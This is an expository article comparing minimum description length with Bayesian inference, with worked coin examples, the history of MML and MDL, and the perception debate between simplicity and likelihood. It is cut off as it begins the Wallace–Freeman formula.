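# Minimum description length and Bayesian inference: where they are equivalent and where they differ

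## Code lengths, probabilities and Bayes' rule

Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle for choosing the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the hypothesis itself. A Bayesian assigns each hypothesis a probability before seeing the data, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to one. The two methods often pick the same hypothesis because an efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p, so short descriptions correspond to high probabilities.

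Peter Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the link between compression and learning with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line computer program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than the string itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and it lies between the other two because a good code can shorten it by a fixed proportion. Any regularity in data can be used to compress them, so the amount of compression can measure how much regularity someone has found.

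### Prefix codes and the Kraft inequality

A code gives each item in a set its own string of 0s and 1s, called its codeword. Messages usually contain many items in a row, so a receiver has to know where one codeword stops and the next begins. If three symbols have the codewords 0, 10 and 01, the string 010 could mean the first symbol followed by the second, or the third followed by the first. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver recognises each one as soon as its last digit arrives. Using a prefix code does not require longer codewords because, as Grünwald notes, for every code whose messages have only one reading there is a prefix code with exactly the same codeword lengths.

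Here is a prefix code for an alphabet of four symbols.

| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| c | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| d | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The string 0100110111 can only be decoded as a, b, a, c, d. One can find the codewords with Huffman's construction, which repeatedly joins the two least probable items into one, adding their probabilities, until a single item is left. Dowe (2010) works through it step by step in *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models, Statistical Consistency, Invariance and Uniqueness*. In this alphabet, c and d join first to make an item of probability 1/4, that item joins b, and the result joins a. Each join is a fork in a tree, and the turns from the root to a symbol give its codeword.

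Could a cleverer code make all four codewords shorter? It could not, because short codewords are a limited resource, and the Kraft inequality gives the limit. A binary prefix code with lengths l₁, l₂, …, lₘ exists if and only if

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … + 2^(−lₘ) ≤ 1.

To see why, think of all the very long strings of 0s and 1s. Half of them begin with 0, a quarter with 10, and in general a codeword of length l uses up a share 2^(−l) of them. No string can begin with two different codewords of a prefix code, so the shares never overlap and cannot add up to more than the whole. In the other direction, if the shares do fit, one can hand them out from the largest to the smallest without running out of room. The code in the table uses 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, which is exactly 1, so nobody can shorten one codeword without lengthening another. Lengths of 1, 1, 2 and 2 would need a total share of 3/2,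 and no prefix code has them. (The inequality carries the name of Leon Kraft, who published it in 1949, though Dowe reports a common belief that several people knew it earlier.)

### From probabilities to lengths and back

The shares in the Kraft inequality behave like probabilities because they are positive numbers that sum to at most one. This lets us convert code lengths to probabilities and back.

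Given a probability distribution P, we can assign each item x a codeword of length −log₂ P(x), rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up can only make the shares smaller, so they still sum to at most one, and by Kraft's inequality a prefix code with these lengths exists. Conversely, a prefix code with lengths L(x) defines a distribution P(x) = 2^(−L(x)), which also sums to at most one by Kraft's inequality. If the sum is less than one, the code leaves some room unused and the distribution is "defective", meaning it behaves as if the missing probability belonged to an outcome that never occurs. For example, a code that uses two bits for each of four symbols corresponds to the uniform distribution, with probability 1/4 for each. The code in the table corresponds to the probabilities printed beside it.

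Those probabilities are powers of 1/2, so the ideal code lengths are whole numbers. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the ideal lengths are about 1.32, 1.74, 2.32 and 3.32 bits, and rounding each one up gives 2, 2, 3 and 4. The average length rises from 1.85 bits to 2.4, which is worse than ignoring the probabilities and using two bits for every symbol. Designing one code for the whole sequence, instead of coding each symbol separately, means rounding only once. A message of a thousand symbols is then less than one bit longer than its ideal length.

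MDL goes further and ignores rounding altogether because, as Grünwald stresses, its users never transmit anything. They compare lengths, so MDL treats any length function that satisfies the Kraft inequality as a code, even if the lengths aren't whole numbers. For example, a code that gives 0s a probability of 4/5 assigns 0.32 bits to each 0 and 2.32 bits to each 1 in the third of Grünwald's strings. The average is about 0.72 bits per digit, so the 10,000 digits need some 7,200 bits.

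A length of −log₂ p is also the best choice on average. Take two symbols that occur with probabilities p and 1−p, and encode them as if the probabilities were q and 1−q. The expected length per symbol is

−p log₂ q − (1−p) log₂ (1−q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1−p)/(1−q), which holds only when q = p. Dowe extends the argument to any number of symbols. The minimum is the entropy of the distribution, which is 1.75 bits per symbol for the alphabet in the table. If the four symbols turned up equally often, the same code would average 2.25 bits per symbol, 0.25 bits more than the plain two-bit code. The number of extra bits caused by using the wrong probabilities grows in proportion to the length of the message.

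The correspondence between codes and distributions is mathematical, so using the code for a distribution P does not require believing in P. Grünwald stresses that one can encode data this way with no idea what produced them, or while doubting that any distribution did. Much of the dispute between MDL and Bayesian inference is about whether a distribution chosen for its short codes should count as a belief.

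The code must be fixed before the data arrive. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits and far fewer short codewords, so any given code can shorten fewer than one string in 2^k by more than k bits. A fair coin therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a string that the code shortens by more than 20 bits. But anyone who has already seen the string can invent a code that assigns it the single digit 1. We learn nothing from that compression, just as we would learn nothing from a prior probability made up after seeing the result.

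### Bayes' rule on a coin

A drawer holds four fair coins and one bent coin that lands heads with probability 3/4. Someone takes a coin at random, tosses it eight times, and gets six heads and two tails in a particular order. Is the coin fair or bent?

Each candidate is a *hypothesis*, meaning a single probability distribution over possible data. Before the tosses the fair coin has probability 4/5 and the bent one 1/5; these are the *priors*. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that actually came up. For a coin with probability θ of heads this is θ⁶(1−θ)², which comes to 1/256, or 0.0039, for the fair coin and 0.0111 for the bent one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

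P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D).

Here H is the hypothesis and D is the data. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The denominator is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities. In this example it is 0.8 × 0.0039 + 0.2 × 0.0111, or about 0.0053. The posterior is 0.58 for the fair coin and 0.42 for the bent one.

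The fair coin is therefore the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) hypothesis, the one with the highest posterior probability. Choosing by likelihood alone would have picked the bent coin, under which the tosses are nearly three times as probable. With twelve heads in sixteen tosses, the evidence would outweigh the prior, and the bent coin would have the higher posterior probability, 0.67.

In the MDL literature, a *model* is a family of distributions. For example, the Bernoulli model is the set of all possible coins, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, separates two levels of inference. The first level assumes a model and infers which values of its parameters are plausible. The posterior is then a density over θ, and the MAP value is the peak of that density, which is a less robust choice than the most probable item in a list. The second level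 assesses how plausible the model is as a whole. This requires the model's *marginal likelihood*, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior on the parameters. MacKay calls it the "evidence".

With a uniform prior over θ, the marginal likelihood of a sequence of six heads and two tails is the integral of θ⁶(1−θ)² from 0 to 1, which equals 6! × 2! / 9!, or 1/252. The fair coin gives the data a probability of 1/256, and the best coin in the family, with θ = 3/4, gives about 1/90. The corresponding code lengths are 7.98 bits for the whole family, 8 for the fair coin, and 6.49 for the best coin, which can only be identified after seeing the tosses. The family does barely better than the fair coin, even though it contains the best one, because the marginal likelihood also averages over coins that predicted the tosses badly. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*,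 point out that the averaged distribution is not itself a member of the family. After one head, it raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas any single coin's probability of heads stays the same.

The effect can be very large when the models differ more. MacKay asks what rule generates the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. "Add 4" fits them perfectly, but so does a cubic formula with fractional coefficients, which predicts −19.9 and 1043.8 as the next two numbers. If the first number and the step could each have been any integer from −50 to 50, the arithmetic model gives the data a probability of (1/101)², or about 0.0001. The cubic model has three fractional coefficients, and under a similarly broad prior it gives the data a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The odds are therefore about forty million to one for the arithmetic model, a gap of about 25 bits, even though the calculation includes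 no prior preference for simplicity. MacKay acknowledges that the exact figure depends on the ranges he assumed for the unknowns.

### Where the idea came from

Minimum message length (MML), an openly Bayesian method, began in the mid-1960s, when Chris Wallace and his master's student David Boulton at the University of Sydney took up a classification problem: given measurements on many samples, decide how many kinds of thing are present and which sample belongs to which kind. Boulton thought of a classification as a way to record the measurements briefly. Wallace wanted a Bayesian analysis, with priors that took account of how precisely the data could pin down each class. In *A Brief History of MML*, a 2003 seminar, Wallace recalled weeks of "waving arms and shouting at each other", after which they did the mathematics separately and came back with the same answer. *An information measure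 for classification* (Wallace and Boulton, 1968) defines the best classification as the one that gives the briefest record of the measurements, and notes that minimising the total message length amounts to maximising the posterior probability. Their program sorted seal skulls from around the world into six groups that matched the experts' species fairly well, apart from some splits between males and females and two species that zoologists have since merged. In *Statistical and Inductive Inference by Minimum Message Length* (2005), Wallace doubted that they would ever have connected inference with brief encoding without Boulton's insight.

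The engineer Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978). The number of digits needed to write down a sequence of observations depends on the model one assumes, and Rissanen proposed choosing the model that makes this number smallest. This determines both how many parameters to use and what their values should be. Wallace recalled sending Rissanen some of his own papers, but credited him with finding the idea independently. Grünwald says that Rissanen knew of Wallace's work before 1978 but drew mainly on Akaike, whose own criterion for choosing models dates from 1973, and on Kolmogorov's theory of complexity. Rissanen's outlook continued to differ from Wallace's. He refused to assume that any distribution had generated the data, and Roos's *Minimum Description Length Principle* describes MML as a Bayesian approach and MDL as non-Bayesian.

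The name "MDL" now covers three things. The oldest is the two-part code, in which one describes a hypothesis, then describes the data with its help, and picks the hypothesis with the smallest total length. The modern version uses universal codes for inference. A universal code for a family of distributions compresses any data nearly as well as the family's best member would. The third is an idealised version that allows any computer program as a description and looks for the shortest, which no algorithm can find in general. Some authors also use "MDL" for a formula that adds a penalty of (k/2) log₂ n bits for a model with k parameters and n observations. This formula is a large-sample approximation from Rissanen's early work, and Grünwald warns that it often performs poorly in practice.

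## The translation between shortest description and most probable hypothesis

Suppose exactly one hypothesis in a finite or countably infinite list is true. Let L(H) be the number of bits used to describe a hypothesis H, and L(D|H) the number of bits used to describe the data D with the help of H. Two-part MDL picks the hypothesis with the smallest L(H) + L(D|H). If L(H) = −log₂ P(H) and L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), this sum equals −log₂[P(H) × P(D|H)], so the same hypothesis has the largest P(H) × P(D|H). By Bayes' rule, it is also the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis, the most probable one given the data.

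### The derivation

Start from Bayes' rule and take −log₂ of both sides. Products become sums:

−log₂ P(H|D) = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H) + log₂ P(D).

Because −log₂ is a decreasing function, the hypothesis with the largest posterior has the smallest −log₂ P(H|D). The term log₂ P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so dropping it doesn't change which one is best. This leaves −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H), which is L(H) + L(D|H). *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) derives MDL from Bayes' rule in this way. The survey *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) states the result as a single equation, in which the hypothesis that minimises description length equals the one that maximises the posterior.

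Running the algebra backwards gives more than the winner. Write T(H) for the total length L(H) + L(D|H). Then 2^(−T(H)) is exactly P(H) × P(D|H), and dividing by the sum of these terms over the whole list gives the posterior:

P(H|D) = 2^(−T(H)) / (sum of 2^(−T(H′)) over every hypothesis H′ on the list).

The total lengths therefore determine the whole posterior distribution. A hypothesis whose total is d bits shorter than another's is 2^d times as probable, so a gap of ten bits means odds of 1,024 to 1.

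The hypotheses must form a list, finite or infinite, because each one needs its own codeword. A parameter that can take any value between 0 and 1 has more possible values than there are codewords, and its prior is a density, so P(H) can't be replaced with a code length. An infinite list limits the choice of prior. At most 2^k hypotheses can have codewords of k bits or fewer, so the codewords must eventually grow without limit. The hypotheses also can't have equal priors, because infinitely many equal positive numbers can't add up to one.

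### Three coins

Three coins with heads-probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. The codeword lengths of 1, 2 and 2 bits correspond to priors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Someone tosses one of these coins ten times and gets eight heads and two tails in a particular order.

| Heads-probability | Bits for the coin | Probability of the tosses | Bits for the tosses | Total bits | Posterior |
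|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.000977 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 0.156 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.006257 | 7.32 | 9.32 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.004305 | 7.86 | 9.86 | 0.344 |

Under the 0.75 coin, each head takes 0.415 bits and each tail takes 2 bits, so the tosses take 8 × 0.415 + 2 × 2 = 7.32 bits. Heads take fewer bits under the 0.9 coin, at 0.152 each, but each tail takes 3.32 bits, and the two tails add more than the eight heads save. Under the fair coin, each toss takes one bit, the same as writing the results down directly.

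The usual Bayesian calculation gives the same result. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the tosses gives 0.000488, 0.001564 and 0.001076, which are 2^(−11.00), 2^(−9.32) and 2^(−9.86). Dividing each by their sum, 0.003129, gives the last column. The 0.75 coin beats the fair coin by 1.68 bits, or odds of 3.2 to 1, and the 0.9 coin by only 0.54 bits, or odds of about 1.45 to 1.

Only differences in length matter here. If the record gave only the number of heads, not their order, the data would be 45 times as probable under each coin, because eight heads in ten tosses can occur in 45 orders. Every total would drop by 5.49 bits, and the ranking and the posterior would stay the same.

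### What the algebra leaves open

The derivation works for any prior, so it can't show that short hypotheses tend to be true. Suppose the designer of the codebook had given the one-digit codeword to the 0.9 coin and two-digit codewords to the others. The totals would then be 12 bits for the fair coin, 9.32 for the 0.75 coin and 8.86 for the 0.9 coin, so the 0.9 coin would win with a posterior of 0.54. MDL works equally well with either codebook. The fair coin had a shorter description in the original because the designer gave it a shorter codeword, perhaps because most coins are fair or 0.5 is a tidy number. Calling a hypothesis "simple" because its codeword is short adds no evidence for it. According to Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, the central question about the principle of parsimony is when and why parsimony matters. The derivation doesn't answer that question.

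Vitányi and Li point out that we usually don't know the prior. They say MDL "in a sense" replaces this unknown probability, which depends on the thing under study, with a fixed one that depends on how we encode the hypotheses. The choice of codebook matters most when data are scarce. After ten tosses, it determined which coin had the shortest total. With a hundred tosses and eighty heads, the original codebook gives totals of 101, 75.2 and 80.6 bits, and the altered one gives 102, 75.2 and 79.6, so the 0.75 coin has the shortest total by more than four bits under both. Vitányi and Li note that for many families of hypotheses the likelihood comes to outweigh the prior as data accumulate.

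The derivation also assumes codes that waste no bits. Waste in the code for hypotheses is harmless if it lengthens every codeword by the same amount. If three coins have the codewords 00, 01 and 10, and 11 is unused, each coin takes 2 bits when log₂ 3, or 1.58, would be enough. The extra 0.42 bits appear in every total and cancel, which leaves the posterior for equal priors.

Waste in the code for the data is more serious, because it can differ from one hypothesis to another. If we round the code length for the tosses up to whole bits, the three coins need 10, 8 and 8 bits. The totals become 11, 10 and 10, so the 0.75 coin now ties with the 0.9 coin instead of beating it. Encoding each toss separately is worse still. No prefix code can give heads or tails less than one bit, so the tosses take 10 bits under every hypothesis. The totals are then 11, 12 and 12, and the fair coin has the shortest.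 Converting those totals back into probabilities gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as the priors.

Practical compressors waste many bits in this sense. Hurwitz and colleagues report that gzip shrinks one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best program on the same benchmark reaches about 97 megabytes, counting the size of each program. Gzip's code lengths still correspond to some probability distribution, but no gzip user would choose that distribution to describe English.

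Leaving out L(H) also changes the result. Hurwitz and colleagues describe a classifier that builds one compression model for each class and assigns a new item to the class whose model encodes it in the fewest extra bits. That rule uses only L(D|H), so it finds the most probable class only if the classes have equal priors. If nine emails in ten are spam, the full rule adds 0.15 bits for spam and 3.32 bits for non-spam. It would therefore classify an email as spam even if the non-spam model encoded it in three fewer bits.

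### Score, answer and procedure

It follows from the algebra that MDL and Bayesian inference use the same score, but not that they give the same answers or are the same method. People who call them equivalent may mean any of these three things.

When the description lengths match the probabilities, total length and the product of prior and likelihood rank the hypotheses in the same order from best to worst, whatever the data, so no experiment could favour one score over the other.

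The same score can lead to different answers depending on how people use it. Two-part MDL reports one hypothesis, here the 0.75 coin. A Bayesian can report the same coin and add that its posterior is only 0.50, so there is an even chance that another coin produced the tosses. The total lengths contain this information too, but keeping only the minimum discards it. Predictions can also differ. Vitányi and Li imagine a coin whose heads-probability is either 1/3, with posterior 2/3, or 2/3, with posterior 1/3. The more probable hypothesis puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 1/3, while averaging over both gives 4/9. With the three coins the gap is small, since the most probable coin gives 0.75 and the average over all three is 0.763.

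The procedure may differ as well, and so may the meaning of each number in it. One person sets the prior for the fair coin at 1/2 because they counted the coins in a bag and half were fair. Another chooses 1/2 because that is how strongly they believe the coin is fair, and a third because they gave the fair coin a one-digit codeword. The arithmetic is the same for all three, but they can be wrong in different ways. A recount could show that the first person's figure is false, and the second person could be overconfident. The third may have designed a wasteful code, but a code can't be false. Much of a long dispute in the psychology of perception comes from confusing these meanings.

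### The dispute over what people see

An image on the retina is compatible with countless arrangements of objects, yet people usually see just one. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz held that they see the arrangement most likely to be there, which psychologists call the likelihood principle. ("Likelihood" here means the posterior probability of an interpretation.) The rival simplicity principle grew out of Gestalt psychology. In 1953 Julian Hochberg and Edward McAlister gave it a form close to MDL, proposing that people tend to see the organisation that takes the least information to describe.

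The simplicity and likelihood principles often agree. Van der Helm's *Simplicity in perceptual organization* discusses a drawing that people readily see as a parallelogram lying on top of another shape. The hidden part of the lower shape could have many forms, and people complete it in the simplest way, as the simplicity principle predicts. A supporter of the likelihood principle can reply that a more complicated shape would produce this drawing only if it lay in a rather coincidental position. In the 1980s each camp offered examples it thought the other couldn't explain, and the other usually found an answer. Both eventually accepted that a theory needs to include how good an interpretation is in itself and how well it accounts for the image from this viewpoint. These are L(H) and L(D|H), or the prior and the likelihood in Bayesian terms.

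In 1996 the cognitive scientist Nick Chater argued that the two principles are equivalent, using mathematics parallel to that of MDL. In 2014 Thornton wrote in *Infotropism as the underlying principle of perceptual organization* that the equivalence "is now widely assumed".

Peter van der Helm, a psychologist at Leuven, has rejected this translation since 2000. In *Dubious Claims about Simplicity and Likelihood* (2020), he sets out four formulas that are easy to confuse.

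| Starting point | Formula to maximise | Formula to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities p | p(H) × p(D given H) | −log₂ p(H) − log₂ p(D given H) |
| Lengths C of the shortest descriptions | 2^(−C(H)) × 2^(−C(D given H)) | C(H) + C(D given H) |

Van der Helm puts MML in the top row, since its message lengths come from probabilities, and MDL in the bottom row. Moving along a row changes only the notation, but moving between rows can change the numbers themselves, because an object's frequency in the world need not equal 2^(−C), where C is the length of its shortest description. He compares treating the rows as equivalent to treating Newton's *ma* and Einstein's *mc²* as equivalent because both have the form *mX*. In *Bayesian confusions surrounding simplicity and likelihood in perceptual organization* (2011), he writes that claims of equivalence "confused subjective probabilities" with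 objective ones. In *On Bayesian Simplicity in Human Visual Perceptual Organization* (2017), he calls equating improbability with complexity "wishful thinking at best".

This objection is sound, as the three coins show. If Helmholtz's principle is about how often things occur, the codeword 0 for the fair coin respects it only if half the coins in the bag are fair, and choosing a codebook doesn't change that proportion. But Chater may have meant more than a change of notation. Feldman (2004), in *Bayes and the Simplicity Principle in Perception*, says that Chater's argument rests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and links short descriptions to interpretations that are objectively likely. Feldman finds the argument persuasive in the abstract but notes that the agreement is asymptotic, holding in the limit as the number of elements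 in the image grows. For any particular image and coding language, the two principles can disagree by an arbitrarily large amount. Chater (2003) later stressed that the algorithmic definition of simplicity applies to single objects, while Shannon's depends on assigning them probabilities.

Van der Helm also thinks that many people have misread the physicist David MacKay, whose textbook compares "add 4" with a cubic formula. MacKay concluded there that MDL had no apparent advantages over a direct probabilistic approach. According to van der Helm, MacKay was discussing MML, which is openly Bayesian, so this conclusion is unsurprising. Confusing MDL with MML matters little for a fixed list of hypotheses, because the formulas agree whenever the description lengths match the probabilities. It matters more when readers conclude that the lengths must match the frequencies of things in the world.

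### When would simple interpretations be true?

Van der Helm describes an imaginary world in which simplicity would be a good guide, based on MacKay's argument that complex models spread their probability over more possibilities. In this world, every level of complexity is equally likely, and so is every object within a level. There are about 2^C objects of complexity C. With levels of one, two and three bits, for example, there are two, four and eight objects. Each level has probability 1/3, so a single object has probability 1/6 at the lowest level, 1/12 at the next and 1/24 at the highest. Each extra bit halves the probability, exactly as in 2^(−C). The priors of the two principles would therefore coincide in this world, but Helmholtz's principle does not imply that levels of complexity are equally likely in the real one.

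Feldman's paper shows how much depends on which alternatives receive equal prior probability. Suppose an observer sees two line segments that look parallel. On one interpretation they are parallel, and on the other they point in arbitrary directions and look parallel by accident, which happens with probability 1/16. An observer who gives the two interpretations equal prior probability should prefer the parallel one by 16 to 1. Specifying either interpretation takes 1 bit, and the second takes another 4 bits to encode the accident.

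Suppose instead that the observer spreads probability evenly over all possible images. Parallel pairs make up only a small part of these, so the parallel interpretation has a prior of 1/17, or 4.09 bits, and the arbitrary one has a prior of 16/17, or 0.09 bits. The accident still adds 4 bits to the arbitrary interpretation, so both totals are 4.09 and the observer has no reason to prefer either. Feldman shows that the tie occurs however improbable the accident is. He argues that an even spread over images can't explain perception, since people clearly prefer the parallel interpretation, so he adopts equal priors over interpretations. These priors still favor special arrangements, because they give a tiny set of images as much probability as a huge one.

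The same problem affects van der Helm's estimate of how far simplicity can be trusted. He relies on a theorem from algorithmic information theory that limits how far an object's real probability can be from 2^(−C), with a looser limit when the probability distribution itself takes more bits to describe. He expects simplicity to give poor priors because the world contains a great many shapes, but good likelihoods because a given scene allows only a few kinds of spatial arrangement. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, so a complicated distribution allows a large gap but doesn't imply one. He also argues that simpler objects belong to smaller classes and so probably occur less often. This treats all objects as equally probable, much as Feldman's second observer treats all images as equally probable. His claim about edges is only that there is no reason to assume straight ones are more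 common than curved ones, which is easier to defend.

Good likelihoods may be enough in everyday life. People move around and see the same scene from several viewpoints, and the posterior after one glance can serve as the prior for the next. As glances accumulate, the starting prior matters less, as it did after a hundred coin tosses. Van der Helm concludes that a visual system built for efficiency would, as a side effect, be accurate enough to guide action.

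### Predictions that fit both accounts

The psychologist Rob van Lier and colleagues built a model in 1994 that adds the two kinds of complexity, and van der Helm applies it to pairs of line segments. An interpretation's total complexity is the number of lines and angles needed to describe the objects, plus the number of coincidences their relative position requires. Two segments that form a T require one coincidence, because the end of one has to fall on the other. A hook, where two ends meet at an angle, requires two. Two segments that form a single straight line require three, because the ends have to meet and the directions have to match.

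| Figure | Cost as one object | Cost as two objects | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments in no special relation | 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Two objects |
| T-junction | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Two objects |
| Hook | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | One object |
| Straight line | 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | One object |

The simpler interpretation changes between the T and the hook, and in a 2007 experiment with twelve such figures, Feldman found that people's judgements change there too. This supports the simplicity account, but a Bayesian can explain much of it too. Feldman uses the same counts of coincidences with equal priors. He treats a high count as favouring an interpretation, because an interpretation that allows only a narrow range of images gains more support when the image falls within that range. Van Lier's model instead counts coincidences against an interpretation that leaves them unexplained. The values in the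 table are numbers of parameters, and nobody has shown that each parameter corresponds to exactly one bit. The ranking stays the same if every parameter takes the same number of bits, but the odds between interpretations depend on that number.

Some figures seem to cause trouble for both principles. In 2019 Baingio Pinna and Livio Conti studied how switching lines between black and white changes the shapes people see, and argued that neither principle could account for the results. They also remarked in passing that the object with the shortest description is the most likely one. Van der Helm disputed both claims. He replied that the shortest description of a figure has to include where its lines switch colour, so an interpretation whose shapes each keep one colour has a shorter description, and that a Bayesian can build the effect of contrast into the probabilities. He still doubted that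 either principle explains every such effect. Pinna and Conti (2020), in *On the Role of Contrast Polarity*, rejected his criticisms point by point. They note that when the outline of an eight-pointed star is part black and part white, people tend to see it split into separate pieces, although a star with black and white edges would be a simpler interpretation.

### Marr's levels

David Marr, a vision scientist, proposed in his 1982 book *Vision* that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical machinery, such as neurons or silicon.

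At the computational level, the MDL–Bayes identity covers what is computed but not why. A theory that minimises total description length and one that maximises posterior probability assign the same interpretation to every image if their code lengths equal the corresponding negative log probabilities. The theories can still differ on why a brain should do this. For Helmholtz the purpose is to get the world right, while for defenders of simplicity it is to describe the world concisely, with accuracy as a by-product.

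The identity hardly constrains the algorithm. Feldman gives an example with figures whose interpretations form a hierarchy, each a special case of the one above it. Collinear segments, for instance, are a special case of parallel ones. Suppose the observer knows only which interpretations are consistent with the image, and starts with equal priors. The Bayesian answer is then the most specific interpretation that fits. An observer can find it by moving down the hierarchy without calculating any probabilities, and its choices will match those of a perfect Bayesian. Feldman concludes that this simplicity rule is Bayes' rule with a particular choice of priors, and that the observer's place on a continuum of such rules reflects its tacit assumptions about the environment.

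Van der Helm also separates what people see from how the brain arrives at it, and says that neither principle explains how. A single image may have so many candidate interpretations that checking them one at a time could take longer than the age of the universe. Researchers in the likelihood tradition tend to propose shortcuts for the search, while those in the simplicity tradition propose codes that show how the brain might structure each candidate, though the codes alone don't make the search fast enough. If probabilities and description lengths correspond, the interpretations people choose can't show which of the two the brain stores. Timing, errors under pressure or recordings from neurons might help.

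Choices can, however, distinguish the two principles when their priors differ. Van der Helm recommends testing such cases because he expects the likelihoods to be nearly the same. This requires measuring how often things occur, which he doubts anyone can do for whole objects, though it does seem possible for simple features. He cites studies in which people's sensitivity to lines at different angles appears to follow how common those angles are in the world. He treats this as a matter of how the visual system detects features, which leaves open how it combines them into objects. A direct test would need an image with two interpretations that fit it equally well, one simple but rare and the other complicated but common.

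## Hypotheses with real-valued parameters

Each of the three coins in the last section had its own codeword. That scheme doesn't work for a coin whose probability of heads, θ, can be any number between 0 and 1, because the prior on θ is a density. Most statistical models have real-valued parameters like θ.

### Why a density has no code length

Suppose the prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The probability that θ lies between 0.70 and 0.71 is the density times the width, or 0.01. The probability that θ is exactly 0.7 is zero, so the ideal codeword for that value would be infinitely long. Taking −log₂ of the density instead gives 0 bits for every value of θ, which violates the Kraft inequality. The result also depends on the units. If we write θ as a percentage, the density is 1/100, and every value gets 6.64 bits.

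Switching to percentages adds the same amount to every coin's negative log density, so the ranking stays the same. Nonlinear changes of scale can alter it. After eight heads and two tails, a uniform prior gives a posterior density proportional to θ⁸(1−θ)², so the MAP estimate is θ = 0.8. The same coins can be described by their log odds, φ = ln(θ/(1−θ)), the scale that logistic regression uses. On this scale the same prior has density θ(1−θ), because equal steps in φ cover shorter stretches of θ near 0 and 1. The posterior density in φ is therefore proportional to θ⁹(1−θ)³, which peaks at φ = 1.10, so the MAP estimate is now the coin with θ = 0.75, even though the prior and the tosses are the same.

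Lanterman (2000) calls the often-repeated equivalence between MAP and MDL a potentially misleading oversimplification for this reason in *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*. Real-valued data do not cause this problem, because rounding measurements to a fixed precision adds the same number of bits under every hypothesis, and those bits cancel in the comparison. The best precision for a parameter differs between hypotheses, so the bits added by encoding parameters more precisely do not cancel.

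Thinking in terms of code lengths makes it harder to misuse probability densities. Valpola (2000), in *Information-theoretic approaches to learning*, notes that anyone counting the bits needed to encode a real number has to choose a precision. The precision defines a small volume around the value, and the prior gives that volume a probability mass. Valpola suspects that some approximate learning methods first derived from coding owe much of their success to the widespread misuse of densities and MAP estimates elsewhere.

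### How precisely to state a parameter

Let the sender and receiver agree on a grid of values for θ with spacing s, and let π(θ) be the prior density. (Formulas from here on use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Each grid value stands for an interval of width s, with prior probability of about s × π(θ), so encoding it takes −ln s − ln π(θ) nats. Halving the spacing adds one bit to this length.

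A coarse grid makes the encoded data longer, because the nearest grid value may fit the data worse than the best θ does. The log-likelihood is usually approximately quadratic near its peak, so an error of e in θ adds about ½Je² nats. The curvature J is the *Fisher information*, the expected value of −d²/dθ² ln p(x|θ) over data x generated with parameter θ. The larger J is, the easier it is to distinguish neighbouring values of θ from the data. For n tosses of a coin, J = n/(θ(1−θ)), so a hundred tosses give 400 for a fair coin and about 10,100 for a coin with θ = 0.99.

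If the rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2, the average of e² is s²/12. The expected length that depends on s is therefore

−ln s + s²J/24.

Setting the derivative to zero gives −1/s + sJ/12 = 0, so s = √(12/J). Since 1/√J is roughly the standard error of the estimate, the best spacing is surprisingly coarse, at about 3.5 standard errors. Rounding then adds an average of half a nat, or 0.72 bits, to the code length at any sample size. With ten tosses and θ near 0.77, the spacing is 0.46, nearly half the whole range. With a thousand tosses, it is 0.046.

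Wallace and Boulton averaged over the rounding error in this way in 1968, and so did Rissanen in his first MDL paper. Lanterman recounts that in 1983 Rissanen switched to minimising the worst case, in which the best θ lies halfway between two grid values. The loss in that case is s²J/8, and the best spacing is 2/√J. By these formulas, Rissanen's finer grid makes the average message 0.31 bits longer than Wallace's and the worst message 0.65 bits shorter.

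Both grids produce the term (k/2) log n. The Fisher information in n independent observations is n times the information in one, so the best spacing shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the codeword for θ grows by ½ log₂ n bits. A model with k parameters therefore needs (k/2) log₂ n bits, plus an amount that doesn't grow with n. Grünwald compares this with a more obvious code, which reserves a codeword for every frequency of heads that could occur in n tosses. Those frequencies are 1/n apart, and specifying one takes log₂(n+1) bits. With 10,000 tosses, the obvious code uses 13.3 bits for the parameter, about twice the 6.6 bits of ½ log₂ n, because it records differences too small to detect from the data.

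### The Wallace–Freeman formula

Putting the best spacing back into the total gives the message length that Wallace and the statistician P. R. Freeman published in 1987. For k parameters it is

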